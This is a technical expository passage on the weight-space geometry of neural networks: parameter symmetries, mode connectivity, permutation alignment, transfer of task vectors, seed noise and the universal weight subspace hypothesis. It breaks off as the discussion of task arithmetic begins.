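Transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image models, have more symmetries than this. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Attention layers move information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Feed-forward layers process each token separately with ordinary hidden units. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out the changes that leave the output alone:

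| Part of the transformer | Change | Why the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | Reorder them | The next matrix has its columns in the new order |
| Attention heads | Reorder them | The layer adds up the heads' outputs, and order does not affect a sum |
| Gated feed-forward units | Multiply part of a unit's signal by a non-zero number | The next matrix divides by the same number |
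| Residual stream | Rotate it in every layer at once | Matrices that take values from the stream undo the rotation, and matrices that add to it apply the rotation |
| Inside one head | Multiply paired matrices by an invertible matrix and its inverse | The two cancel in the product |

The rotation works because the only nonlinear step on the residual stream is a normalisation. The simplest form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its size, which rotation does not change. Many models use LayerNorm instead, which one can rewrite as RMSNorm by absorbing its learned settings into neighbouring weights.

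The change inside a head takes a little algebra. A head decides how much each token draws on each other token from the scores X·W_Q·(X·W_K)ᵀ, where X holds the token vectors and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Replacing W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ gives

$$XW_QM\,M^{-1}W_K^{\top}X^{\top}=XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}$$

so the scores do not change. The same cancellation applies to the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. If the head works in 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 adjustable entries, although some ways of encoding word order, such as RoPE, restrict the choice for queries and keys. A single entry of W_Q therefore has no meaning by itself. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accordingly compare heads by their products, for the same reason that one should compare LoRA updates by BA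 and not by B and A.

### Lengths and angles depend on the coordinates

Reordering or rotating every model in a collection in the same way preserves all distances and angles between the models. Reordering only one model changes its distance from all the others, as the two-unit network shows.

Rescaling is worse, because it changes lengths and angles even when every model undergoes the same change. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x might start with weights (1, 1) and be fine-tuned to (2, 2) in one run and (2, 0) in another. The first model outputs 4x and the second outputs 0. Their task vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 in all three networks leaves their functions unchanged, but the task vectors become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is now 0.9998, from which a researcher would conclude that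 the two runs had taught the model nearly the same thing.

Models fine-tuned from the same base checkpoint avoid the ordering problem because they start with the same arrangement of units and usually stay close to it. Subtracting the base weights therefore compares each weight with its own earlier value. The scale problem remains in principle. The usual ways of initialising and training a network probably keep its weights from becoming as lopsided as 10 and 0.1, but the cosine between two task vectors still partly depends on how scale happens to be distributed across the base checkpoint's layers.

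### Can reordering remove the barriers?

In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured that loss barriers exist between separately trained networks because their units are in different orders. As *REPAIR* (2022) restates it, the conjecture holds that all solutions SGD finds for a sufficiently wide network on the same task have no barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. The survey *Model Merging* (2026) suggests that connectivity between such networks may exist but be hidden.

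*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak and a strong form of the conjecture. In the weak form, reordering one of any two networks can remove the barrier between them, but the reordering may depend on the pair. In the strong form, each network can be reordered once so that no pair has a barrier between them. A researcher looking for a politeness direction across separately trained models would need the strong form, because only it would give all the models a common coordinate system.

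Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find a good reordering. The most widely used, weight matching, requires no data. Each row of a first-layer weight matrix holds the input weights of one unit, so if row 7 in network A closely resembles row 30 in network B, the two units probably compute the same feature. The method looks for the permutation π that maximises the dot product of the two weight vectors,

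$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathrm{vec}(\Theta_A)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(\pi(\Theta_B))$$

which also minimises the distance between the networks, because reordering does not change a vector's length. For the two-unit networks above, the dot product is −4 as they stand and 4 after a swap.

Reordering the units of one layer in a deep network also reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for the others. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all the layers together is NP-hard when there are more than two layers, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best. Their method therefore reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Choosing the best order for a single layer is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers one of 512 jobs, which fast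 algorithms can solve exactly. The method cycles through the layers until nothing changes, which generally takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

The results supported the conjecture for small image classifiers. Ainsworth and colleagues report the first zero barrier between two separately trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. They also matched simple networks at successive stages of training and found that connectivity appeared only gradually. The units of two networks therefore seem to become matchable during training, as one would expect if both were learning similar features.

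### Where reordering fails

On ImageNet, a barrier remained after matching. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that it would be lower for a wider network. *REPAIR* identifies another cause, variance collapse. In an averaged network, the activations of hidden units vary less from one input to the next as the layers get deeper, until they are almost constant.

Imperfect matching can reduce the variance of activations in the averaged network. Suppose two matched units each have variance 1 and their activations have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 1 for a perfect match but 0.75 at ρ = 0.5. This reduction can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* restores the averaged network's activation statistics to the level of the two originals. Some of the barrier therefore comes from a fault in the averaging that researchers can correct without finding a better match.

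Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect. SGD would not normally find these solutions, so the example does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on training as well as architecture.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, show that rescaling can make barriers arbitrarily high. In the two-weight network, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give f(x) = x. At the midpoint both weights are 5.05, so the output is about 25.5x, and for an input of 1 the squared error is about 600. Reordering hidden units can't remove this barrier because there is only one unit. Zhao and colleagues prove that barriers can also be arbitrarily high in a broad class of deeper networks, even when the units of the last hidden layer may be reordered. They also show that the barrier between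 solutions that differ only by rescaling has an upper limit if the weights stay bounded, and suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the possible solutions. This would explain why researchers find connected networks in practice.

### Transformers need more than reordering

Theus and colleagues tested whether the additional symmetries of transformers could lower the barriers that reordering leaves. They trained small six-layer image transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. Their best method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and adjusts the rewriting of one model by gradient descent. At each step it mixes the two models in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's loss on training data, and changes the rotation and the orders to lower that loss. The models' weights change only through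 these rewritings, so the model at each end of the line still computes its original function.

| Method | CIFAR-10 barrier | CIFAR-100 barrier | GPT-2 barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only on the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

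The methods in the last two rows both use the training loss, but only the method in the last row can rotate the residual stream, and only it brings the image models' barriers to zero. Theus and colleagues also found that learned matching barely changed the orders of heads and units that weight matching had set. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

Li and Shen applied the idea to much larger models that other people had trained and published. Their method, dual learned matching, gives both models adjustable rewritings. They prove that any pair of rewritings is equivalent to a single rewriting of one model relative to the other, so the method has no more freedom than rewriting one model. They attribute the lower barriers to an easier optimisation problem. Most language-model pairs came from Pythia, a family of models with one version trained on the original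 dataset and another trained on the same dataset without duplicates.

| Model pair | No alignment | Weight matching | Theus and colleagues' method | Li and Shen, one model rewritten | Li and Shen, both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
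| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching, which was nearly enough for small image classifiers, barely helped here and sometimes made the results worse. For ViT-L, most of the gain over the earlier method came before Li and Shen rewrote the second model. When the full method left out the symmetries inside attention heads, the barrier for ViT-Base, a smaller image model, rose from 0.82 to 1.48. Size alone does not determine the barrier, since OLMo-7B has about as many weights as the largest Pythia model but a barrier more than eight times as high.

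Li and Shen measured ImageNet accuracy at points on the line between two aligned ViT-L models, and the lowest value was 69.40%. Averaging the models without aligning them gave chance accuracy. The original models scored 85.82% and 82.97%, so the lowest accuracy measured on the line was more than 13 points below that of the weaker model.

Calling the 160M-parameter barrier near zero needs more caution. Li and Shen measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on text from Wikipedia. Along the line, it started at 71.3, fell to 45.4 after a tenth of the way, climbed to 82.5, fell again to 47.8 and ended at 64.7. The barrier of 0.18 compares the peak with the two ends. The convexity gap, which Juneja and colleagues used to group their text classifiers, also counts the rise between the two dips and is about 0.58 here. For Pythia-6.9B, the convexity gap is about 0.48, compared with a barrier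 of 0.18. The dips probably arise because Li and Shen trained the rewritings on text from the same Wikipedia collection. The rewritings could not change the original models, but they could adapt the mixtures between them to that kind of text.

The mixtures also fell short of a fully working model on other tasks. The original Pythia-410M answered 81.5% of a set of science questions correctly, the unaligned mixture 31.5% and the aligned mixture 60.0%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, the original scored 66.4% and the aligned mixture 55.7%, hardly better than the unaligned one at 55.4%. Li and Shen acknowledge this shortfall and suggest that training the rewritings for longer might reduce it.

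Learned matching is also a less demanding test than a straight path alone, because it involves a search. For Pythia-160M, the rotation and the maps inside the heads contain about a million adjustable numbers. That is not even as many as 1% of the model's weights, and adjusting them cannot change what either original model computes. Success is therefore still evidence that the two models are organised alike, but it is weaker evidence than a low barrier between two networks that nobody has adjusted.

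### Giving each unit a fixed identity

Instead of aligning networks after training, one could build them so that each unit learns the same feature in every run. One way is to fix some of the weights in advance. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study layers with weights

$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W$$

where W is trainable, F and D are fixed and shared by all runs, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If D contains zeros in different places for different units, each unit lacks a different set of inputs, and swapping two units generally changes the function. The exact permutation symmetry is gone.

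Bürgin and colleagues found that this does not always make separately trained networks comparable. When they set the fixed part F to zero, the barriers between networks remained high, and reordering the units lowered them about as effectively as in ordinary networks. This happened because real inputs are redundant. A unit that does not receive a given pixel can often infer that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, so it can still learn almost any feature that another unit could.

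Bürgin and colleagues distinguish units by the size of the weights each needs to pick up a given feature. Suppose a layer's inputs carry two signals, a and b, as four values (a, εa, b, εb), where ε is a small number. Unit 1 receives the first and fourth values, and unit 2 receives the second and third. Unit 1 can pick up a with a weight of 1, but needs a weight of 1/ε to pick up b at full strength, which is 10 if ε is 0.1. Training tends to favour small weights, so unit 1 will usually learn a and unit 2 will learn b, whatever the random start. If ε were 1 instead, each unit would need the same weight for either signal, and chance would decide which unit learns which.

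Large fixed weights in F can also give units an identity, provided the data vary in enough directions to tell the units apart. To test this, Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on artificial data. They then averaged the weights of two networks, without aligning them first, and compared the accuracy of the result with the average accuracy of the two originals. Accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 points with 32. These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting, but the trend matches their theory. They also argue that large fixed weights limit the features a network can learn.

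These findings complicate any comparison of weights across networks. Besides the exact symmetries in the table above, a network has approximate symmetries that depend on its data and can't be identified from the architecture alone. Two models' weights could be far apart even though their outputs differ only on inputs that neither model will ever receive.

### Carrying a task vector to another base checkpoint

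If weights have no fixed meaning across networks, neither do weight differences. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the two-unit network from the start of this section so that it doubles positive inputs. The first unit's output weight rises from 1 to 2, so the task vector, which lists the changes in input weights and then output weights, is (0, 0, 1, 0). In the swapped network, the first unit handles negative inputs and has an output weight of −1. Adding the same vector sets that weight to 0, so the network outputs 0 for every negative input and treats positive inputs as before. Swapping the task vector's entries in the same way as the units gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which makes the swapped network double positive inputs as intended.

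Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, turned this principle into a method called TransFusion. The practical problem is that a company may release a new version of a base checkpoint after its users have fine-tuned the old one, and some of them may no longer have the data to do so again. If θ_A is the old checkpoint, τ the task vector and θ_B the new checkpoint, TransFusion finds a reordering π that aligns θ_A with θ_B and uses

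$$\theta_B+\pi(\tau)$$

as the fine-tuned version of the new one.

In attention layers, ordinary weight matching may combine units from different heads into one, and the rewritten model then no longer computes what the original did. TransFusion therefore matches whole heads first, then reorders the units within each matched pair. It compares heads by the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered. The method uses no data and no training.

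Rinaldi and colleagues report that the transported vectors improved the new checkpoint on the target tasks, for both images and text, while the model kept its general abilities on a separate set of examples. This shows that the vector carries something usable across checkpoints, but testing whether its whole effect survives would require a comparison with fine-tuning the new checkpoint directly. There is reason to expect that some of the effect is lost, because TransFusion relies only on reordering, which Theus and colleagues found leaves a considerable barrier between transformers. However, a task vector is a much smaller change than the difference between two base checkpoints, so it may tolerate a rougher alignment.

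*Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) uses rotations to transfer task vectors between image transformers with different pretraining. Rotations preserve the length and rank of each vector. Vectors from fine-tuning all parameters transferred less well than vectors confined to LoRA matrices or to the embedding layers of the attention blocks. This may be because a confined change requires good alignment in only a few parts of the network rather than in all of them.

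Other research does not require the two models to be the same size. A rotation matrix can be rectangular, so it can also map a narrow residual stream into a wider one. Theus and colleagues used this to connect image transformers with widths of 256 and 512. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they found a barrier-free path only by shifting the mixing proportions towards the larger one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) tries to transfer task vectors between models of different widths, and *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) tries to transfer them between different architectures.

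Even perfect alignment of the units might not be enough, because the effect of a weight change depends on the activations that reach its layer. If the new checkpoint represents complaints and compliments differently from the old one, a transported politeness vector will act on different features of the text. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* deals with tasks, for which accuracy is a clear measure of success. To test a trait such as politeness, a researcher would have to compare the transported vector with a random vector, the original vector added without alignment, and a politeness vector made by fine-tuning the new checkpoint.

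## How are trained models arranged in weight space?

Models fine-tuned from the same base checkpoint usually keep its ordering of units, so researchers can compare their positions in weight space directly. Several groups have mapped collections of such models to see which ones lie close together and how much of each model's movement from the base is due to chance.

### Regions of fine-tuned language models

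Language models fine-tuned on similar data end up near each other in weight space. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset cluster together. Models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a broader cluster, and models fine-tuned on language tasks in general occupy an even broader region.

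Gueta and colleagues also make the converse claim, that any model in one of these regions performs well, even if no training run produced it. This extends the interpolation claim from lines between pairs of models to whole regions. As a practical test, they fine-tuned models starting from the centre of a region. This did at least as well as starting from the base checkpoint on 11 of 12 datasets, and accuracy was 3.06 points higher on average. The centre is an average of models that had already been trained on more data than the base, so some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from the centre's position.

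A cluster of models also doesn't show that a direction in weight space corresponds to a concept. If all the sentiment classifiers lie in one region, their weights carry information about the task. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* likewise reports that fine-tuned weights reflect the data used to produce them. But the models may share a region because their datasets have similar vocabulary or sentence lengths, and moving further towards that region won't necessarily make a model more sensitive to sentiment.

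### Fifty models that differ only by chance

Repeating the same fine-tuning while changing only the random seed shows how much of a task vector is due to chance. The seed sets the order of the examples and their random alterations. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) used 50 seeds to fine-tune copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, on ImageNet. They then compared the resulting task vectors layer by layer.

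Within each layer, all 50 task vectors had almost the same length, and every pair formed almost the same angle. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller sets of models with other architectures, optimisers and datasets. The pattern weakened when they compared single rows of a weight matrix instead of whole layers, as one would expect if it depends on averaging over many weights.

These two regularities determine the rest of the arrangement. Let *l* be the common length of the task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, let *s* be the cosine between any two of them, and let μ be the average of a very large number of them. Then μ has squared length *l*²*s*, its dot product with each task vector is also *l*²*s*, and

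$$\|\tau_i-\mu\|^2=l^2-2l^2s+l^2s=l^2(1-s)$$

Every model is therefore the same distance from the centre, so the models lie on a thin shell around it. By the same algebra, the offsets from the centre are perpendicular to each other and to μ. Each task vector is the sum of μ, which is the same in every run and accounts for a fraction *s* of the squared length, and seed noise, which differs from run to run.

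Random noise in many dimensions forms a shell, though in two or three dimensions it would be densest in the middle. In a layer with a million weights, the squared length of a noise vector is a sum of a million small random terms. That sum varies little relative to its size, so nearly all noise vectors have about the same length. Jang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned weights in each layer follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, which would produce a shell like this one.

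Their published distances allow a check. They used the average of all 50 models as a stand-in for the true centre. If the seed noise is independent with typical length σ, an average of N of those models should be σ√(1/N − 1/50) from this stand-in. The single models fix σ at 13.27, and the other rows then follow without further adjustment:

| Models averaged | Measured distance from centre | Distance predicted by independent noise | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets (%) |
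|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | (used for the fit) | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 7.43 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

The shifted test sets contain pictures unlike the training photographs, such as sketches. Accuracy rises on both kinds of test set as the average approaches the centre, so removing seed noise improves the model slightly.

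Jang and colleagues also replaced the seed noise with artificial random noise, which they added to the central model and matched in each layer to the spread of the real fine-tuned models. The resulting networks were about as accurate as fine-tuned and averaged models. This is good evidence that the part of a task vector that changes with the seed does nothing useful for ImageNet. It also shows that random perturbations of this size are nearly harmless around a good solution, though the experiment does not test them on the base checkpoint.

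### How many runs does it take to find the shared part?

A researcher who wants a politeness vector is interested in the shared part, but a single fine-tuning run gives the shared part plus noise. Averaging N runs leaves the shared part alone and divides the squared length of the noise by N. The cosine between the average and the shared part is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{s+(1-s)/N}}=\sqrt{\frac{Ns}{1+(N-1)s}}$$

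If *s* is 0.25, one run has a cosine of 0.50 with the shared part, an angle of 60 degrees. Averaging ten runs raises the cosine to 0.88, an angle of about 29 degrees.

The value 0.25 is only an illustration, but the real one can be estimated from published distances. Jang and colleagues' merging method, also called Model Stock, averages two fine-tuned models, then moves along the line from that average towards the base checkpoint, stopping at the point nearest the centre. It keeps a fraction *t* = 2*s*/(1 + *s*) of the averaged task vector, which is the square of the cosine above for N = 2. The geometry implies that this step also multiplies the squared distance from the centre by *t*. The distance fell from 9.19 to 7.62, so *t* is about 0.69 and *s* about 0.52. Because the method works layer by layer, these estimates combine layers with different angles. Biases and the final classifier had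 smaller angles between seeds, and therefore less noise, than the attention and feed-forward matrices.

Putting this value into the formula, together with the cosines estimated earlier from Neyshabur and colleagues' distances, gives:

| Case | *s* | One run | Two runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Photographs (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
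| CLIP on ImageNet (Jang and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A single run gives a rather poor estimate of the shared direction, but ten runs give a good one, at least for image models of this kind.

Averaging over seeds can't separate a concept from anything else that stayed constant across the runs. Ten models trained to be polite on the same customer-service logs would all also learn about refunds, so their average would include both politeness and refunds. To remove the refund component, the researcher would have to vary the logs as well as the seed.

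Even the clean shared direction in Jang and colleagues' experiment has more than one effect, since moving along it improves performance on ImageNet but, beyond some point, reduces it on other pictures. They mapped the error on a plane through the base checkpoint, one fine-tuned model and the centre. For every shifted test set, the best point was on the line from the base to the centre, but it was much closer to the base for pictures very unlike ImageNet. Moving back from the two-model average towards the base raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 47.8% to 50.4%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (80.2% and 80.3%).

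### When is a right angle informative?

Seed noise also makes different tasks look less related than they are. Suppose a fraction *s* of each task vector's squared length comes from a part that is the same across seeds, and these parts have a cosine of *r* between two tasks. If the noise in the two runs is independent, the cosine between a single run of each task will be about *rs*. With *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.25, the measured cosine would be only about 0.1. Two runs of the same task, with *r* = 1, would have a cosine of only about 0.25. A report of a low cosine between two tasks should therefore include the cosine between two runs of the same task.

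Chance alone also produces low cosines. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in *n* dimensions is the sum of *n* terms, each about 1/*n* in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The terms mostly cancel, which leaves a typical cosine of about √*n* × 1/*n*, or 1/√*n*. In 768 dimensions, a common width for a small transformer, the typical cosine is 0.036. The angles between random vectors then have a standard deviation of about 2 degrees around 90, so roughly 95% of pairs are between 86 and 94 degrees apart.

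An angle of 89 degrees between the vectors for politeness and arithmetic is weak evidence that the network represents the two separately. An angle of 60 degrees between two politeness vectors would be much more informative, because its cosine of 0.5 is about 14 standard deviations from the mean for random vectors in 768 dimensions.

The baseline must also account for any constraint the vectors share. If all the task vectors varied along only 16 directions, random vectors with the same constraint would typically have a cosine of 0.25 in magnitude, and their angles would spread about 14 degrees around 90. A cosine of 0.2 would then mean very little, even in a model with billions of weights.

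Perpendicular weight changes can still be informative when there are similar training runs to compare them with. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one language model on the same reasoning data with six different loss functions. Three of them produced almost the same weight change, with cosines of at least 0.97. These were imitation of example solutions and two variants of it, one that filters out bad solutions and one that weights solutions by a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, changed the weights in a perpendicular subspace. It also led to a loss barrier and higher accuracy, scoring 93.5% on a set of school mathematics problems against 87 to 88% for the others.

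The right angle is meaningful here because other losses on the same data gave nearly parallel changes, and DPO also differed in independent measurements. However, the 0.97 is not comparable with the 0.52 between CLIP seeds, because Nikolich and colleagues changed only the loss. If they kept the order of the examples the same, the runs also shared their seed noise. The experiment suggests that the direction of a weight change depends on the training method as well as the skill being taught.

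### The universal subspace hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025) attracted wide attention for a much bolder claim. It proposes that networks of the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task, training data or random starting weights. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining a few fixed directions. For example, a flat sheet of paper through the centre of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room.

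The revised paper analyses more than 1,200 models. The largest collections are 500 LoRA updates for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and about 500 image transformers (ViTs) downloaded from the public repository Hugging Face. The smaller collections include 177 GPT-2 models, 50 Llama models with eight billion parameters, 20 image generators and several sets of ResNet-50 classifiers.

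The analysis is a form of PCA that uses parts of models, rather than whole models, as its data points. In the simplest version, Kaushik and colleagues take one layer's weight matrix from every model and pool the rows of these matrices. They subtract the average row from each row and keep only the leading PCA directions. To reconstruct a model, they replace each of its centered rows with the nearest combination of these directions and add the average row back.

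The main test was on five ViTs that had not been used to find the directions. Reconstructed from 16 directions per layer, these models averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals. For models that had been used to find the directions, the reconstructions averaged 94.1% and the originals 94.4%. Every reconstructed model kept its own first and last layers.

When models share 16 directions for the rows of a weight matrix, each row still has its own 16 coefficients, so a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,288 numbers that can vary from one model to another. Some versions of the method also compress the columns, which reduces this number further. But a shared 16-dimensional row space still leaves room for hundreds of task vectors to be perpendicular to each other, so it implies little about the angles between models.

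### What a shared base would explain

The obvious alternative explanation is that the models resemble each other because they are slightly altered copies of one network. A commenter called modeless argued this on the forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), saying that the 500 ViTs are fine-tuned versions of a single base model and that the subspace is therefore universal only for that base. Kaushik and colleagues describe the ViTs as varied in their initialisation and did not curate the collection. An anonymous comment does not settle the models' ancestry, but the objection is serious because the way the method subtracts the average makes it especially sensitive to a common base.

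A small example shows why. Suppose the base checkpoint has one matrix with rows (10, 0) and (−10, 0). One fine-tuned model changes the first row to (10, 1), and another changes it to (10, −1). The average of the two models' four rows is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. PCA then finds that the horizontal direction accounts for 400/402, or 99.5%, of the variation. Reconstructing both models from that direction alone would appear accurate, but it would turn both back into the base checkpoint because fine-tuning changed only the vertical coordinates.

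Subtracting the average *model* instead would remove the base and leave only (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first rows. PCA would then find the vertical direction. Kaushik and colleagues discuss this kind of centring in their theoretical section and note that their algorithm departs from it. They also acknowledge that their theorems are about how well a shared subspace can be estimated, and do not prove that a low-dimensional one exists.

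Other evidence suggests that fine-tuned models keep some of the structure of their pretrained base. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) examines how the singular values of language models' weight matrices cluster. The pattern was similar within a model family and markedly different between families, and LoRA fine-tuning did not change it. The standard deviations of the weights, by contrast, changed quickly during fine-tuning and became similar across different models trained on the same data.

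The ViT result therefore needs a comparison with a model that combines the fine-tuned first and last layers with the base checkpoint's middle layers. Such a model might do well. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, training only a new final layer on top of the unchanged CLIP model gave 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet, about four points less than fine-tuning the whole network. The reconstructed ViTs lost 3.5 points. The models and datasets differ, so this doesn't show that the reconstruction lost everything specific to the task, but we can't rule that out from the accuracy figures alone.

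### LoRA updates and networks trained from scratch

LoRA updates avoid this problem because they contain only the change from the base. Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation among the 500 Mistral updates. Updates reconstructed from these leading directions worked well, both on the tasks used to find those directions and on new tasks, while updates reconstructed from the remaining directions did far worse.

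The leftover directions are an easy baseline to beat, since PCA puts as little of the variation as possible into them. The common directions could also come from how the runs were initialized rather than from the tasks. LoRA training usually begins with random numbers in the matrix A and zeros in B. These updates have rank 16, so each A has 16 rows. If all 500 runs used the same random seed, they started from the same 16 rows, and PCA would find about 16 common directions in A even if the tasks had nothing in common. Repeating the analysis on updates trained with different seeds would test this. Kaushik and colleagues also note as a limitation that they analysed A and B separately, not the product BA.

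Networks trained from different random starts are the best answer to the objection about a shared base, and the revised paper includes several sets. The results for ResNet-50 classifiers were as follows:

| Models | How the directions were chosen | Original accuracy (%) | Reconstructed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, some fine-tuned and some trained from scratch | From all five | 90.9 | 87.6 |
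| The same set, pet breeds only | From all five | 93.5 | 83.8 |
| Nine trained from scratch | From the other eight, keeping 60% of the variation | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Nine trained from scratch | From the other eight, keeping 80% | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Nine trained from scratch | From the other eight, keeping 95% | 81.0 | 80.9 |

The figures for the nine models are averages over the five datasets on which Kaushik and colleagues tested them. The choice of rows explains these figures, which would otherwise be surprising because the earlier evidence on parameter symmetries implies that separately trained networks should have little in common until someone aligns their units. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and for the nine models Kaushik and colleagues treated each filter as a separate row. A 3 by 3 filter is a list of nine numbers, so the "low-dimensional subspace" is part of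 a space that has only nine dimensions. Many of ResNet-50's filters are 1 by 1, so each is a single number, which the method cannot compress.

Cutting the weights up this way also avoids the ordering problem. The top-left corner of a filter means the same thing in every network, whereas unit 7 does not, and pooling all the filters discards the order of the units. The structure shared by the nine networks is therefore a set of typical filter shapes, such as edges and blobs, which fits older findings that image networks learn similar filters in their first layer. This similarity between small pieces of the networks does not place the nine models in a common region of weight space. The experiment with 20 image generators also used 3 by 3 filters.

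A third set, of 20 networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape, does not depend on filters. Kaushik and colleagues reconstructed each network using directions that kept 95% of the variation, and they included that network when finding the directions. The average distance between the generated points and the true shape still rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between shapes.

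Kaushik and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of good models. They score each collection by its size and the regularity of its weight matrices, and prefer to use layers that score at least 0.2. The nine ResNets score 0.018 overall. The score is meant as a rough guide, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the researchers can count a good reconstruction as support and blame a bad one on the collection.

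### Can training succeed inside a small subspace?

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable coordinates that lets training reach nearly full performance. It can be much smaller than the number of weights. If a billion-weight model can learn a task by moving along 1,000 fixed directions, the task's intrinsic dimension is at most 1,000 for that model.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They fixed the shared directions, trained only the coefficients on a new dataset, and compared the result with training all 86 million weights of a ViT:

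| Dataset | All 86 million weights (%) | About 10,000 coefficients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| Food | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| Flowers | 98.8 | 90.1 |

On most of these datasets, 10,000 numbers were nearly enough. This helps reduce storage and training compute, but it doesn't show that the subspace is special, because a pretrained model can also learn many tasks in a subspace of randomly chosen directions. Researchers often use such random subspaces to estimate intrinsic dimension. We could conclude that the shared directions capture something about the tasks only if they outperformed an equal number of random ones.

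Even if the shared directions outperformed random ones, that would not show that any of them corresponds to a concept. Suppose two of the shared directions are *u* and *v*. Replacing them with *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* gives the same subspace, so the reconstructed models and their accuracy stay the same. But if *u* controlled politeness and *v* controlled the length of replies, each of the new directions would change both.

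## What happens when weight differences are added and subtracted?

According to the composition claim, adding weight differences adds their effects on behaviour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested this and two related operations, subtraction and analogy. Each operation produces a vector τ, which they apply to the base checkpoint as

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\tau$$

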